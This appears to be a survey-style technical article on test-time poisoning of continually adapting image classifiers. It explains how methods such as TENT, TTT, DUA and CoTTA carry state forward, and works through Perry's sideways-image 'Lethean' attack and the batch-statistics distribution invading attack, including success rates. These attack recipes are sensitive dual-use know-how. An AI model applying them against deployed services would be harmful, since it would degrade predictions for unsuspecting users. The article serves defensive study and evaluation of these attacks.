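# Test-time poisoning of continually adapting vision models

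## How models adapt to test images, and where harm can persist

Test-time adaptation (TTA) means updating a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment. In computer vision, the typical case is an image classifier that receives pictures unlike those in its training set, such as ones that are fogged, blurred, grainy, or shot with a failing sensor. The model adjusts some of its internal numbers to the incoming images, so the operator doesn't have to collect and label new pictures and train it again. In continual adaptation, each update builds on the last, and the model never goes back to its starting weights. Anyone who can submit an image can therefore change the model that later users get. In test-time poisoning, an attacker exploits this by submitting poisoned samples, which are images picked or altered so that the model's update on them does harm.

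Harm can outlast an attack only in what the updating method keeps from one batch of images to the next. Some methods recompute everything from each new batch and keep nothing, while others accumulate changes for as long as images arrive.

### Corrupted images and a shared stream

The source model is the trained model before any test-time update. It usually does well on images like its training images and badly on degraded ones. Researchers measure the gap on three standard test sets, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made these in 2019 by adding artificial corruptions to the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and ImageNet (a thousand). The sets contain 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation), each at five levels of severity (Sun, Wang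 and colleagues, 2019, *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*). Many experiments on adaptation use only level 5, the harshest.

Networks can be much less accurate on corrupted images than on the originals. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) found that a standard network misclassified 43.5% of the most severely corrupted (level-5) images in CIFAR-10-C. Its error rate ranged from 9.3% for changed brightness to 72.9% for impulse noise. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that was 93.0% accurate on the original images but only 19.2% accurate on images with severely reduced contrast.

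Retraining a model on new kinds of images is often impractical. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) notes that the model's supplier may withhold the training data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, that reprocessing the data may take too much computation, and that the new images have no labels when they first appear. This leaves only the model and the unlabelled images to work with.

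Test images arrive as a stream. At step $t$ the model receives an image or a batch $x_t$, returns its predictions, and updates its weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, without access to later images. Cong and colleagues also assume that many users feed one pipeline and share one set of parameters, so poisoned samples queue together with benign samples (the inputs of ordinary users). Poisoning depends on this assumption, which does not hold in every deployment. A web service that classifies uploaded pictures and adapts on them fits it exactly. A car that adapts to its own camera receives no images from other users, so an attacker would have to put something in front of the lens.

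### Normalisation statistics, kept or thrown away

Much of TTA works on the normalisation layers of a network. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *AcTTA*, still described the adjustment of these layers as the most common form of adaptation. A batch-normalisation layer takes each activation $x$ (an intermediate number inside the network) and rescales it:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

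The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are the batch-normalisation statistics, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are affine parameters learned by gradient descent. During training, the layer keeps running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, and afterwards it ordinarily uses those frozen averages to normalise every input. Fog or lost contrast shifts the activations away from these averages, so every later layer receives inputs on the wrong scale.

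The repair that needs the least compute ignores the stored averages and recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch, without any learning. In the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues found that this alone cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 43.5% to 20.4%. But it also makes the prediction for each image depend on the other images in its batch, even if they are unrelated. This dependence lasts only one batch, because the next batch has its own mean and variance. It does not arise in networks with layer normalisation (common in vision transformers) or group normalisation, which compute their statistics within a single image.

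DUA, short for dynamic unsupervised adaptation, takes a middle course and lets the stored averages drift. Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, expand each incoming image into a small batch of flipped, cropped and rotated copies, 64 in their experiments, measure the mean $\mu_k$ of its activations, and mix it into the running value:

$$\hat{\mu}_k = (1-r_k)\,\hat{\mu}_{k-1} + r_k\,\mu_k, \qquad r_k = \rho_k+\zeta, \qquad \rho_k = \omega\,\rho_{k-1}$$

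The variance follows the same rule. The average starts from the source statistics, with $\rho_0 = 0.1$, $\omega = 0.94$ and $\zeta = 0.005$, and the network's other weights stay fixed. The first image gets a weight of 9.9%, and the weight then falls towards 0.5%. These settings imply that after 100 images the source statistics still make up about 12% of the average, and the first image about 1.3%, two and a half times the share of the hundredth. An attacker's image therefore counts for more if it arrives early. The weight limits only the image's share of the average, not how far its activations can be from those of other images.

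DUA carries its running mean and variance from one image to the next. Cong and colleagues write that, because of the momentum design, a disturbance of these statistics persists and affects later data. Mirza and colleagues seem to find otherwise. They let a detector of cars and pedestrians adapt from clear weather to fog and back, twice. It fell only slightly below its clear-weather baseline (5.8% worse at iteration 100) and quickly regained it, which they attribute to the unchanged weights. Both descriptions fit the formula. At the momentum floor of 0.5%, an old disturbance loses half its weight over roughly 140 images, so it persists for a while but fades. It fades only while updates continue, so a model that an operator freezes just after a disturbance keeps it. Cong and colleagues evaluated DUA as its official code does, by adapting on a few images and then freezing the statistics.

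### Learning from rotations, learning from confidence

Test-time training (TTT) changes the weights of the network by gradient descent and therefore needs something to learn from that requires no human label. Sun and colleagues used rotation. They turn each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the network predict the angle, a task whose correct answer the software always knows. The network has the shape of a Y. A shared feature extractor forms the stem, one branch names the object, and the other names the rotation. Training optimises both tasks jointly, so TTT cannot take an ordinary finished classifier off the shelf. At test time the method holds the object branch fixed and lowers the rotation loss $\ell_s$ on the new image by adjusting the shared extractor $\theta_e$:

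$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_e}\,\ell_s(x_t;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (0.001 in the experiments) and $\theta_s$ is the rotation branch. The model classifies each image after updating on it, so the image influences its own classification.

The two versions of TTT differ in whether harm from one image can affect later predictions. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on an image, predicts, and discards the change, so the next image starts from the source model. The online version takes one step per image and keeps it, so changes accumulate in the whole shared extractor, on which the fixed object branch depends. Keeping the changes also makes the online version more accurate. On CIFAR-10-C it often beat a jointly trained but unadapted model by more than ten percentage points, and on corrupted ImageNet images its accuracy was still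 rising near the end of a stream of 50,000. An attacker would therefore want to spoil the same accumulated changes that improve the model's accuracy.

TENT (the name stands for test entropy) needs no second task and no special training. It uses the entropy of a prediction, a measure of how undecided the prediction is, which is highest when every class gets equal probability. For class probabilities $p_c$,

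$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

For every batch $x_t$ of $B$ images the method goes through the following steps. It computes $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ from the batch itself, layer by layer, on the way forward. It returns predictions that use these statistics and the affine parameters left by the previous batch. Then it averages the entropy over the batch and takes one gradient step on the scale and shift of every normalisation layer:

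$$(\gamma_t,\beta_t) = (\gamma_{t-1},\beta_{t-1}) - \eta\,\nabla_{\gamma,\beta}\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(\hat{y}_i)$$

TENT updates only the affine parameters, which make up less than 1% of a model's parameters. Wang and colleagues chose this restriction for stability, and they report that updating all parameters never improved on the source model. With a single image, the method could reach zero entropy by assigning all probability to the most likely class, whether or not it is correct. Sharing the parameters across a batch is meant to prevent this.

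An image in a TENT batch thus acts through two channels with very different lifetimes. Through the statistics it alters the predictions for its neighbours in the same batch, and this influence ends there. Through the gradient it alters $\gamma$ and $\beta$, too late for its own batch but in time for all the following ones. The statistics carry nothing forward and the affine parameters do. (So does the optimiser, in a small way: Adam, which TENT uses on the CIFAR sets, keeps running averages of past gradients, and a thorough reset has to clear those as well.)

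Why lower entropy should help at all is an empirical matter. Wang and colleagues showed for TENT that confident predictions are on the whole more often right, and they reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 40.8% to 14.3%. The weakness is visible in the gradient. Differentiating $H$ with respect to the raw score $z_k$ of class $k$ gives

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

so each step pushes up the scores of classes whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$ and pushes down the rest. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the threshold is about 0.36, and only the leading class gains. The true label appears nowhere in the formula. If the leading class is wrong, the step makes the model surer of its mistake.

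Continual adaptation can degrade a model even without an attacker. In the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues fed the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C to one model in sequence. With TENT, the error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last. Recomputing only the normalisation statistics, without carrying over any parameters, gave errors of 42.1% and 41.2% on the same two corruptions. Both methods normalise in the same way, but only TENT updates the affine parameters, so those updates must cause the deterioration.

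### CoTTA and the gradual return to the source

CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues proposed to counter this deterioration, updates all trainable weights, which would seem to make the problem worse, but adds safeguards. It keeps two copies of the network. The student, with weights $\theta$, learns by gradient descent. The teacher, with weights $\theta'$, is a slowly moving average of the student, known as a mean teacher, and produces the answers users receive.

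The teacher also supplies the pseudo-labels, which are predictions that stand in for true labels. To make one, CoTTA first checks how confident the untouched source model is about the image. If the confidence reaches a threshold $p_{th}$, the pseudo-label $y'$ is simply the teacher's prediction. If not, CoTTA takes the image to be far from the training data and averages the teacher's predictions over $N$ randomly altered copies of it:

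$$y'_t = \begin{cases} f_{\theta'_t}(x_t) & \text{if } \mathrm{conf}(f_{\theta_0}(x_t)) \ge p_{th}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} f_{\theta'_t}(\mathrm{aug}_i(x_t)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The experiments on CIFAR images use 32 copies, with changes of colour, position, sharpness and noise. The student then takes one gradient step towards the pseudo-label, and the teacher moves a little towards the student:

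$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta_t} = -\sum_c y'_{tc}\log \hat{y}_{tc}, \qquad \theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Finally comes the random restoration. For each element of a weight tensor $W$ in the student, the method draws a 0 or a 1, with probability $p$ of a 1, and puts the elements that draw a 1 back to their source values $W_0$:

$$M \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p), \qquad W_{t+1} \leftarrow M\odot W_0 + (1-M)\odot W_{t+1}$$

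The CoTTA paper uses $p = 0.01$ in all its experiments. On CIFAR-10-C, continual TENT had an error of 20.7%. The averaged teacher reduced it to 18.3%, adding the altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and adding restoration reduced it to 16.2%. Without restoration, the error still rose slowly late in the stream.

A given weight goes $n$ steps in a row without being restored with probability $0.99^n$, which is just under one half at $n = 69$. After about 69 steps, then, half of the student's weights have returned to their source values at least once. At the batch size of 200 that Cong and colleagues used for TENT, that takes 13,800 images. The next gradient step moves a restored weight again, but over a long stream the average weight has gone only about 100 steps since its last restoration, which keeps the student from drifting ever further from the source model.

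Damage to CoTTA may last longer than a few hundred steps. The student and teacher both carry over between batches, but restoration resets only student weights. The teacher recovers only by averaging in the student's weights, at a rate set by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.999, the teacher would need nearly 700 steps to halve its deviation from the source weights, even if the student returned to them at once. The teacher also produces the pseudo-labels, so a damaged teacher keeps training the restored weights towards its own errors. Restoration counteracts this, but the formulas alone do not determine which effect is stronger.

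Repeating the same test data shows what each method retains. Wang and colleagues tested CoTTA and competing methods on the task of labelling every pixel in street scenes, running each model through the same sequence of fog, night, rain and snow images ten times. The scores below are for the fog images, and higher is better.

| Method | Fog, round 1 | Fog, round 4 | Fog, round 7 | Fog, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
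| Statistics recomputed per batch | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| TENT, never reset | 69.0 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 61.8 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.8 |

The first row is flat because the method keeps nothing from one test image to the next. CoTTA does carry information forward, but its results also stay level, at least on benign images. The comparison is a little unfair to TENT because this network has only one batch-normalisation layer and otherwise uses layer normalisation.

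Many later methods vary these ingredients. RPL, one of the four methods that Cong and colleagues attacked, keeps TENT's affine updates but replaces the entropy with a loss less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. EATA skips images whose entropy exceeds a threshold (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023) and penalises large parameter changes (*Discover Your Neighbors*, 2024). PETAL follows CoTTA but uses the data to estimate each weight's importance and decide which weights to restore, rather than restoring them at random (*Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, 2024). ROID mixes some of the source weights back into the model at every step (Hoang, Vo and Do, *R.I.P*, 2024). These methods were designed to limit the errors that accumulate on benign streams, a risk that *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), another survey, notes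 for entropy methods in particular. A penalty or a pull towards the source weights should also limit an attacker, but an attacker can deliberately look for images that pass EATA's entropy filter.

### Batch-bound, recoverable and lasting damage

Damage from a poisoned sample can take three forms. Batch-bound damage ends with the batch that contains the sample. Recoverable damage persists into later batches but fades once the model receives clean data. Lasting damage remains even after the model receives clean data. "Clean" here means free of the attacker's images, though the data may still include foggy or blurred images, as benign samples in such a stream often are.

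To tell the three apart, an experimenter stops the attack, feeds the model clean data, and measures its accuracy again. Suppose accuracy is 80% before an attack and 50% on the first clean batch after it. Because the drop persists on clean data, it is not batch-bound. If 50 further clean batches bring accuracy back to 79%, the damage was recoverable. If accuracy is still only 52%, the damage has lasted for 50 batches, and the claim should include that number because the model might still recover after 500.

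To measure the harm from poisoning, a comparison model should receive the same benign images without the attack, since continual TENT, for one, can deteriorate by itself. The evaluation images must not repair the model either, so Cong and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 and restored the adapting model to its previous state after each prediction. If poisoned images share a batch with the images under test, the result mixes the influence of the batch statistics with that of the weights carried over from earlier batches. A separate, clean test batch shows only the influence of the weights.

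For each method, the quantity carried forward as the model adapts determines which forms of lasting harm are possible. How clean data changes that quantity gives a first guess about recovery.

| Method | Passes to the next batch | Effect of clean data on it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics recomputed per batch | nothing | none needed; only batch-bound damage is possible |
| TTT, standard | nothing | none needed |
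| TTT, online | weights of the shared extractor | gradient steps with correct rotation labels |
| DUA | running mean and variance | replaces them gradually, if updates continue |
| TENT | affine parameters, not the statistics | gradient steps on the model's own predictions |
| CoTTA | student and teacher weights | gradient steps on the teacher's predictions, with 1% of student weights restored per step |

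DUA is the most likely to recover once clean images return. Its averages come to reflect those images whatever the model predicts, so the damage has to fade with continued updates. Online TTT also gets a correct signal from clean images, but a good rotation score does not guarantee that the extractor suits the fixed object branch again. Recovery is doubtful for TENT and CoTTA, because clean images change the carried weights only through predictions that the attack may have spoiled. In the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues warn that even without an attacker, a continually adapting model may fail to recover on easier data after hard examples. In the extreme case, called model collapse, the model stops predicting one or more classes that still occur in its inputs, and Hoang and colleagues hold that only a reset of all parameters can cure it. An operator who has kept a copy of the source weights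 can always reset the model by restoring them, so damage is lasting only in the sense that the stream will not repair it. But a reset also discards useful adaptation, and someone has to notice that the model needs one.

### Adversarial examples and poisoned training data

Test-time poisoning is easy to confuse with two older attacks. An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation that makes a fixed model misclassify that same input. The attacker looks for

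$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(x',y;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

and the weights $\theta$ do not move. Once the model has answered, the attack is over and nobody else's picture has suffered. In test-time poisoning the attacker's own prediction is beside the point, and the victims are the users whose images come in the same batch or later. The techniques overlap all the same. Cong and colleagues make most of their poisoned samples with a standard algorithm for adversarial examples, and they change what it maximises: the rotation loss against TTT, and the entropy against TENT. Against DUA, which has no loss function to attack, they simply add random noise.

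Poisoning of training data also works through the weights, but during training. The attacker slips samples into the training set, where the model trains on them many times and they can affect all of its parameters. Cong and colleagues describe several ways in which a test-time attacker has a harder job. The model typically sees each poisoned sample once and often updates only a small part of itself. Benign samples that the attacker does not control also keep changing the weights, and a large number of queries may draw attention. However, a test-time attacker needs no access to the training data or the training process, and can begin on the day the service opens.

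## The 2020 Lethean attack on test-time training

The earliest published attack on a continually adapting image classifier appears to be Perry's *Lethean Attack* (November 2020), which reduced an online TTT model's accuracy to chance by feeding it a prepared sequence of images. The attack is named after Lethe, the river of forgetfulness in Greek myth, because it aims to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it trains on new material. Perry designed it by reversing Sun and colleagues' argument for why TTT works.

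### Why practice at rotations improves object recognition

TTT adjusts the shared extractor to get better at naming rotations, although users only care about the names of objects. Sun and colleagues use gradients to explain why this helps. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of the object-naming loss $\ell_m$ with respect to the shared weights, and $g_s$ the gradient of the rotation loss. Each gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and TTT steps against $g_s$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step lowers both losses. The inner product $\langle g_m, g_s\rangle$ measures this agreement and is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.

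They prove the claim for losses that are convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, which means that the gradient changes no faster than a constant $\beta$ allows. For one step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\ell_m(\theta-\eta g_s)\ \le\ \ell_m(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_m,g_s\rangle+\frac{\eta^2\beta}{2}\lVert g_s\rVert^2$$

The middle term is the gain from agreement between the gradients, and the last term bounds how much curvature can reduce that gain. If the inner product exceeds some $\epsilon>0$ and both gradients have norm at most $G$, a learning rate of $\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ lowers the object loss by at least $\epsilon^2/(2\beta G^2)$.

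Deep networks are not convex, so Sun and colleagues also tested the idea empirically. Across 75 test sets, one for each corruption at each severity, they compared the average gradient inner product with the improvement from TTT. The correlation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version. This strongly supports the account for ordinary corrupted images, but an average over a test set is weak evidence about a single image that someone has picked for its gradient.

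The rotation task also has to be meaningful for the image. On video frames, standard TTT raised accuracy for ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but left accuracy for airplanes unchanged at 70.2%. Many airplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and even a person often cannot tell which way is up when a plane is in an empty sky.

### Reversing the gradients

An attacker wants the opposite condition, an image for which $\langle g_m,g_s\rangle<-\epsilon$. The harm is then easier to prove than the benefit was. Convexity alone gives

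$$\ell_m(\theta-\eta g_s)\ \ge\ \ell_m(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_m,g_s\rangle\ >\ \ell_m(\theta)+\eta\epsilon$$

for any positive learning rate, with no need for smoothness. (Perry restates the original theorem with a learning rate of $\epsilon/(\beta G)$, apparently dropping a square, but the reversal does not depend on it.)

A simplified version of a toy model from Sun and colleagues shows the arithmetic. The shared extractor consists of two numbers, $a=(2,1)$. The object branch $v=(1,0)$ predicts $v\cdot a=2$, but the correct answer is 3. The rotation branch $w=(1,1)$ predicts $w\cdot a=3$. Each loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The object gradient with respect to $a$ is then $g_m=(-1,0)$. If the correct rotation label is 4, training on a clean image raises the rotation prediction, while training on a poisoned image that makes the software use the label 2 lowers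 it.

| | Rotation label | $g_s$ | $\langle g_m,g_s\rangle$ | New $a$ | Object prediction | Object loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | – | – | – | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.500 |
| Clean image | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 | (2.1, 1.1) | 2.1 | 0.405 |
| Poisoned image | 2 | (1, 1) | −1 | (1.9, 0.9) | 1.9 | 0.605 |

If the attacker keeps sending the same poisoned sample, $a$ moves towards $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the object loss rises towards 1.125. The updates stop there because the rotation branch predicts 2 and no error remains to correct. In this model, the harm from repeating one poisoned sample is therefore limited, but the limit is more than twice the starting loss.

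The theory covers less than the attack needs. The theorem concerns the loss on the same image that the model has just updated on, whereas an attacker wants to harm other people's images. In the full toy model, where inputs are vectors, the inner product between the object gradient of a victim's image $x'$ and the rotation gradient of a poisoned image $x$ is

$$r_m(x')\,r_s(x)\,(v\cdot w)\,(x\cdot x')$$

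where $r_m$ and $r_s$ are the two prediction errors. A victim whose image has nothing in common with the poison ($x\cdot x'=0$) is unaffected. One whose error happens to have the other sign even benefits.

The attack is also harder against a model that is already good. When the model classifies an image correctly and with confidence, the object loss is close to its minimum and $g_m$ is close to zero, so the poison has hardly any gradient to oppose. The poison can still do harm, because moving the extractor far enough from a good setting in almost any direction raises the loss, but the distance moved then matters more than the initial angle between the gradients. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a sequence of poisoned images does enough harm to predictions on other users' images.

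### A training picture on its side

Picking images by their gradients would require the model's current weights and the true labels. Perry found a much simpler method, which is to rotate images from the training set.

The recipe exploits TTT's assumption that a submitted picture is upright. The labels of its four rotated copies depend on this assumption. If the attacker has already turned the picture by 90 degrees, the copy labelled 0 is actually at 90, the copy labelled 270 is upright, and all four labels are wrong. A model that has learned rotations well will predict the true orientation of a training image, so it incurs a large loss, and the gradient step pushes the extractor to lose distinctions it learned in training.

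TTT assumes that features useful for predicting an image's rotation are also useful for recognizing objects. To the extent that this is true, making the model unlearn rotation prediction also damages object recognition, so the correlation that makes TTT useful on ordinary images also exposes it to this attack. Images whose orientation is hard to tell, such as an airplane in an empty sky, would presumably be less effective as poison.

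The poisoned image is an ordinary photograph turned on its side, and it needs no added noise or optimisation. Users with no bad intentions sometimes upload sideways photographs too, so it is hard to treat one as evidence of an attack.

To save computation, Sun and colleagues suggested updating only on images whose rotation loss exceeds a threshold, which could make poisoning more effective. In their experiments, roughly 80% of test images fell below the threshold, and the remaining 20% contained most of the misclassified ones. A sideways picture has a high rotation loss and would pass this filter. If an attacker supplied 5 of every 100 images, the model would update on those 5 and on about 19 of the 95 benign ones, raising the poisoned share of its updates from 5% to about 21%. A filter that skipped images with a very high rotation loss would catch the poison, but it would also tend to skip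 badly corrupted pictures, from which the model has most to learn.

### From 90.2% to guessing

Sun and colleagues had considered forgetting and did not think it was a problem. They reasoned that past test images had already been classified, and that any image that came back would go through TTT again. They also expected the model to lose little of what it had learned from the training set, since it had trained on both tasks together. Their results on benign streams support this. Accuracy showed no visible trend over 50,000 uncorrupted ImageNet images. On 13 of the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, online TTT even beat a method that had the entire unlabelled test set during training, which they attributed to online TTT being free to forget the training distribution. But they recommended the online version for streams whose images come from one distribution or a smoothly changing one, and an attacker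 has no reason to supply such a stream.

Perry tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, which began at 90.2% accuracy. Every 50 images, Perry froze the model and measured its accuracy on clean test images. After about 1,000 poisoned images, accuracy had fallen to about 10%, the level expected from random guessing among ten classes. The abstract incorrectly calls this "coin-flip accuracy", which would be 50%.

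Online TTT can deteriorate on unsuitable input without any attacker, so the attack needs baselines. (Sun and colleagues report that the online version does not work at all with batch normalisation, because errors in the statistics of tiny batches build up over thousands of steps.) Perry compared the rotated images with sequences of random pixels, images corrupted by Gaussian noise, and images altered by the fast gradient sign method, an early algorithm for adversarial examples that shifts every pixel by a fixed small amount in the direction that raises a model's loss. The abstract describes the competing sequences as ones that "naturally induce forgetting", which fits the noise better than the adversarial examples. Random pixels are the most informative control, since they test whether any unfamiliar input would work as well as the attack.

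The accuracy figure does not show how the model had failed. The CIFAR-10 test set has the same number of images in each class, so a model that answers at random and a model that gives the same class for every picture both score 10%. The second would be model collapse, which an operator could easily spot from the predictions alone.

The count of 1,000 also applies to a case that favours the attacker, in which poisoned images arrive one after another. In a shared service, benign samples would arrive in between, each causing a gradient step with correct rotation labels, so the attacker would probably need more poisoned images.

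### What the attacker had to know

Perry describes an attacker with limited knowledge, who can rotate training images without access to the model's weights or predictions. The attacker must know that the service runs online TTT with rotation as its second task, and needs images from the training set. A white-box attacker, who sees the model's current weights, could also compute the gradients and search for the most harmful image at every step.

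The attacker may not need training images. The labels come out wrong for any picture with an obvious top and bottom, so the attacker's own photographs might work nearly as well. Training images should produce a large loss because the model is most likely to recognise their orientation. If the model was trained on public data such as CIFAR-10, the attacker can easily get the training images anyway.

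### Whether the forgetting lasts

The tests used clean images and frozen weights, so the damage was in the weights rather than confined to the attack batches, and it would have affected later users. But Perry did not let the model adapt to clean data after the attack to see whether it recovered. The experiment therefore does not show whether the damage was recoverable or lasting, and the word "forgetting" does not settle the question.

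In the toy model, clean data fully repairs the damage. Clean images with the label 4 move $a$ from the poisoned endpoint $(1.5, 0.5)$ to $(2.5, 1.5)$, exactly where they would have moved it in the undamaged model. This happens because clean and poisoned steps run along the same line in opposite directions. A real extractor has millions of weights, so its clean steps need not retrace the poisoned ones.

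The closest later test on the same kind of model suggests that poisoned models can recover. Cong and colleagues poisoned TTT with images perturbed to raise its rotation loss, and found that clean data restored its accuracy. Perry's attack used rotated images instead, so this result does not establish whether a model reduced to guessing by that attack would also recover. Cong and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier research on the vulnerability of such models to test-time poisoning, and they did not cite Perry.

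Other researchers have caused forgetting in continual learning with labels, where a model trains on a sequence of tasks and is supposed to retain them all. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022) used five tasks made from handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The victim models used EWC and SI, two methods that penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Crafted noise in the later training data made the classifier forget the first task by the time it had learned the fifth, and accuracy on the first task fell lower than it did with ordinary random noise. Perry also found that crafted poison did more damage than random noise, so in both settings the design of the poison matters, not just how unusual it is.

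Forgetting that persists in a continual learner may fade in a TTT model. A continual learner trains on labelled data and does not normally see its old tasks again, whereas a TTT model keeps receiving images of the kinds of object it has forgotten how to classify.

*BrainWash* (2023) also poisons the latest task so that a continual learner forgets the earlier ones, but its attacker has no access to their data. It considers a "reckless" attacker, who assumes that nobody checks the model, and a "cautious" one, who must keep accuracy on the current task acceptable while the model forgets earlier tasks. Perry's attack is reckless in this sense, since accuracy falls on everything. An operator who occasionally tested the model on a small labelled set would notice, but TTT alone cannot detect the drop because test images arrive without labels.

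## Attacks that work through a shared batch

Perry's sideways pictures harmed later users by changing the model's weights. An attacker can also harm users whose pictures are in the same batch, because most TTA methods make each answer depend on the statistics of the whole batch. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the distribution invading attack (DIA), which exploits that dependence. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) introduced the feature collapse attack (FCA), which does not need one piece of knowledge that DIA requires.

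### One optimisation inside another

A DIA attacker adds a few altered images to a batch without changing anyone else's. Wu and colleagues consider three goals. A targeted attack tries to make the model give one chosen victim image a particular wrong label. An indiscriminate attack tries to cause as many mistakes as possible on the benign images in the batch. A stealthy targeted attack targets one victim image while keeping the other answers correct, so that nobody notices a drop in quality.

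In their set-up the model adapts to a batch first and then classifies it with the updated weights, whereas TENT in its original form answers before the gradient step. The attacker therefore has to choose images with an eye to what the model will become after seeing them:

$$\min_{X_{mal}}\ \mathbb{L}\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta^*(X_B))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*_{\mathcal A}=\arg\min_{\theta_{\mathcal A}}\ \mathcal{L}_{TTA}(X_B;\theta_{\mathcal A},\theta'_{\mathcal B},\theta_{\mathcal F})$$

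Here $X_B$ is the whole batch of poisoned images $X_{mal}$ and benign images. The adapted model $\theta^*$ consists of the parameters $\theta_{\mathcal A}$ that the method trains (in TENT, the affine parameters), the statistics $\theta'_{\mathcal B}$ of the current batch, and the frozen remainder $\theta_{\mathcal F}$. The service's adaptation is the inner problem on the right, and the attacker solves the outer problem on the left. The outer loss $\mathbb{L}$ depends on the attacker's goal. For a targeted attack, it is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction for the victim and the attacker's chosen wrong label. For an indiscriminate attack, it is the negative of the loss on all benign images.

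Wu and colleagues solve this two-level problem with 500 rounds of projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm for adversarial examples. Each round assembles the batch, recomputes the statistics, updates the trained parameters, measures the attacker's loss, and changes each poisoned pixel by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the loss. Differentiating through the parameter update takes a lot of computation. Since TTA methods usually take only one small step per batch, Wu and colleagues leave that update out and assume $\theta'_{\mathcal A}\approx\theta_{\mathcal A}$, which reduces the problem to one level.

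Ignoring the model's parameter update when computing the attack made little difference to its success rate. With 40 poisoned images in a batch of 200 from CIFAR-10-C, the attack on TENT succeeded in 83.9% of trials without the update and 82.8% with it, and including the update took about ten times as much computation. An attacker who ignores the update also doesn't need to know which TTA method the service runs, but can only design the attack to exploit the batch statistics.

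### How one picture shifts its neighbours

If nine ordinary images in a batch of ten have values with mean 0 and variance 1 for one activation, and the attacker's image has the value 10, the batch mean is 1 and the variance is 9.9. A victim image with an activation of 0.5 would be normalised to about 0.5 in an ordinary batch, but here it is normalised to $(0.5-1)/\sqrt{9.9}\approx-0.16$. A network that sets negative activations to zero will then lose the signal. Later layers normalise the altered values using statistics that have also been altered, so small shifts can build up.

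For one layer with weight $w$, a batch of $n$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the effect of the poisoned activation $x_i$ on the victim's output is

$$\frac{\partial f(x_{tgt})}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{w}{n\sigma}\,\big(1+z_{tgt}\,z_i\big)$$

where $z$ is the distance of an activation from the batch mean in standard deviations. (Wu and colleagues print a minus sign inside the bracket, apparently a slip.) Each image's influence shrinks as the batch grows, and it is larger when the poisoned activation is already extreme on the victim's side of the mean.

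Batch size matters little to an attacker who controls a fixed share of the batch. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) kept the poisoned share at about 20% and varied the batch from 16 to 200 images. The targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials at every batch size, although the smallest batches held only about three poisoned images.

### Success by share of the batch

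Wu and colleagues tested DIA on batches of 200 images corrupted at medium severity (level 3). In every batch they picked a victim and a wrong label at random, and the attacker could give the poisoned images any valid pixel values. They attacked TeBN, which only recomputes the statistics for each batch; TENT; and four methods that learn from pseudo-labels, including RPL. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the victim received the attacker's label.

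| Test set | Poisoned images per batch | TeBN | TENT | Lowest of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 25.9 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 55.5 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.8 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 46.8 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 93.7 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
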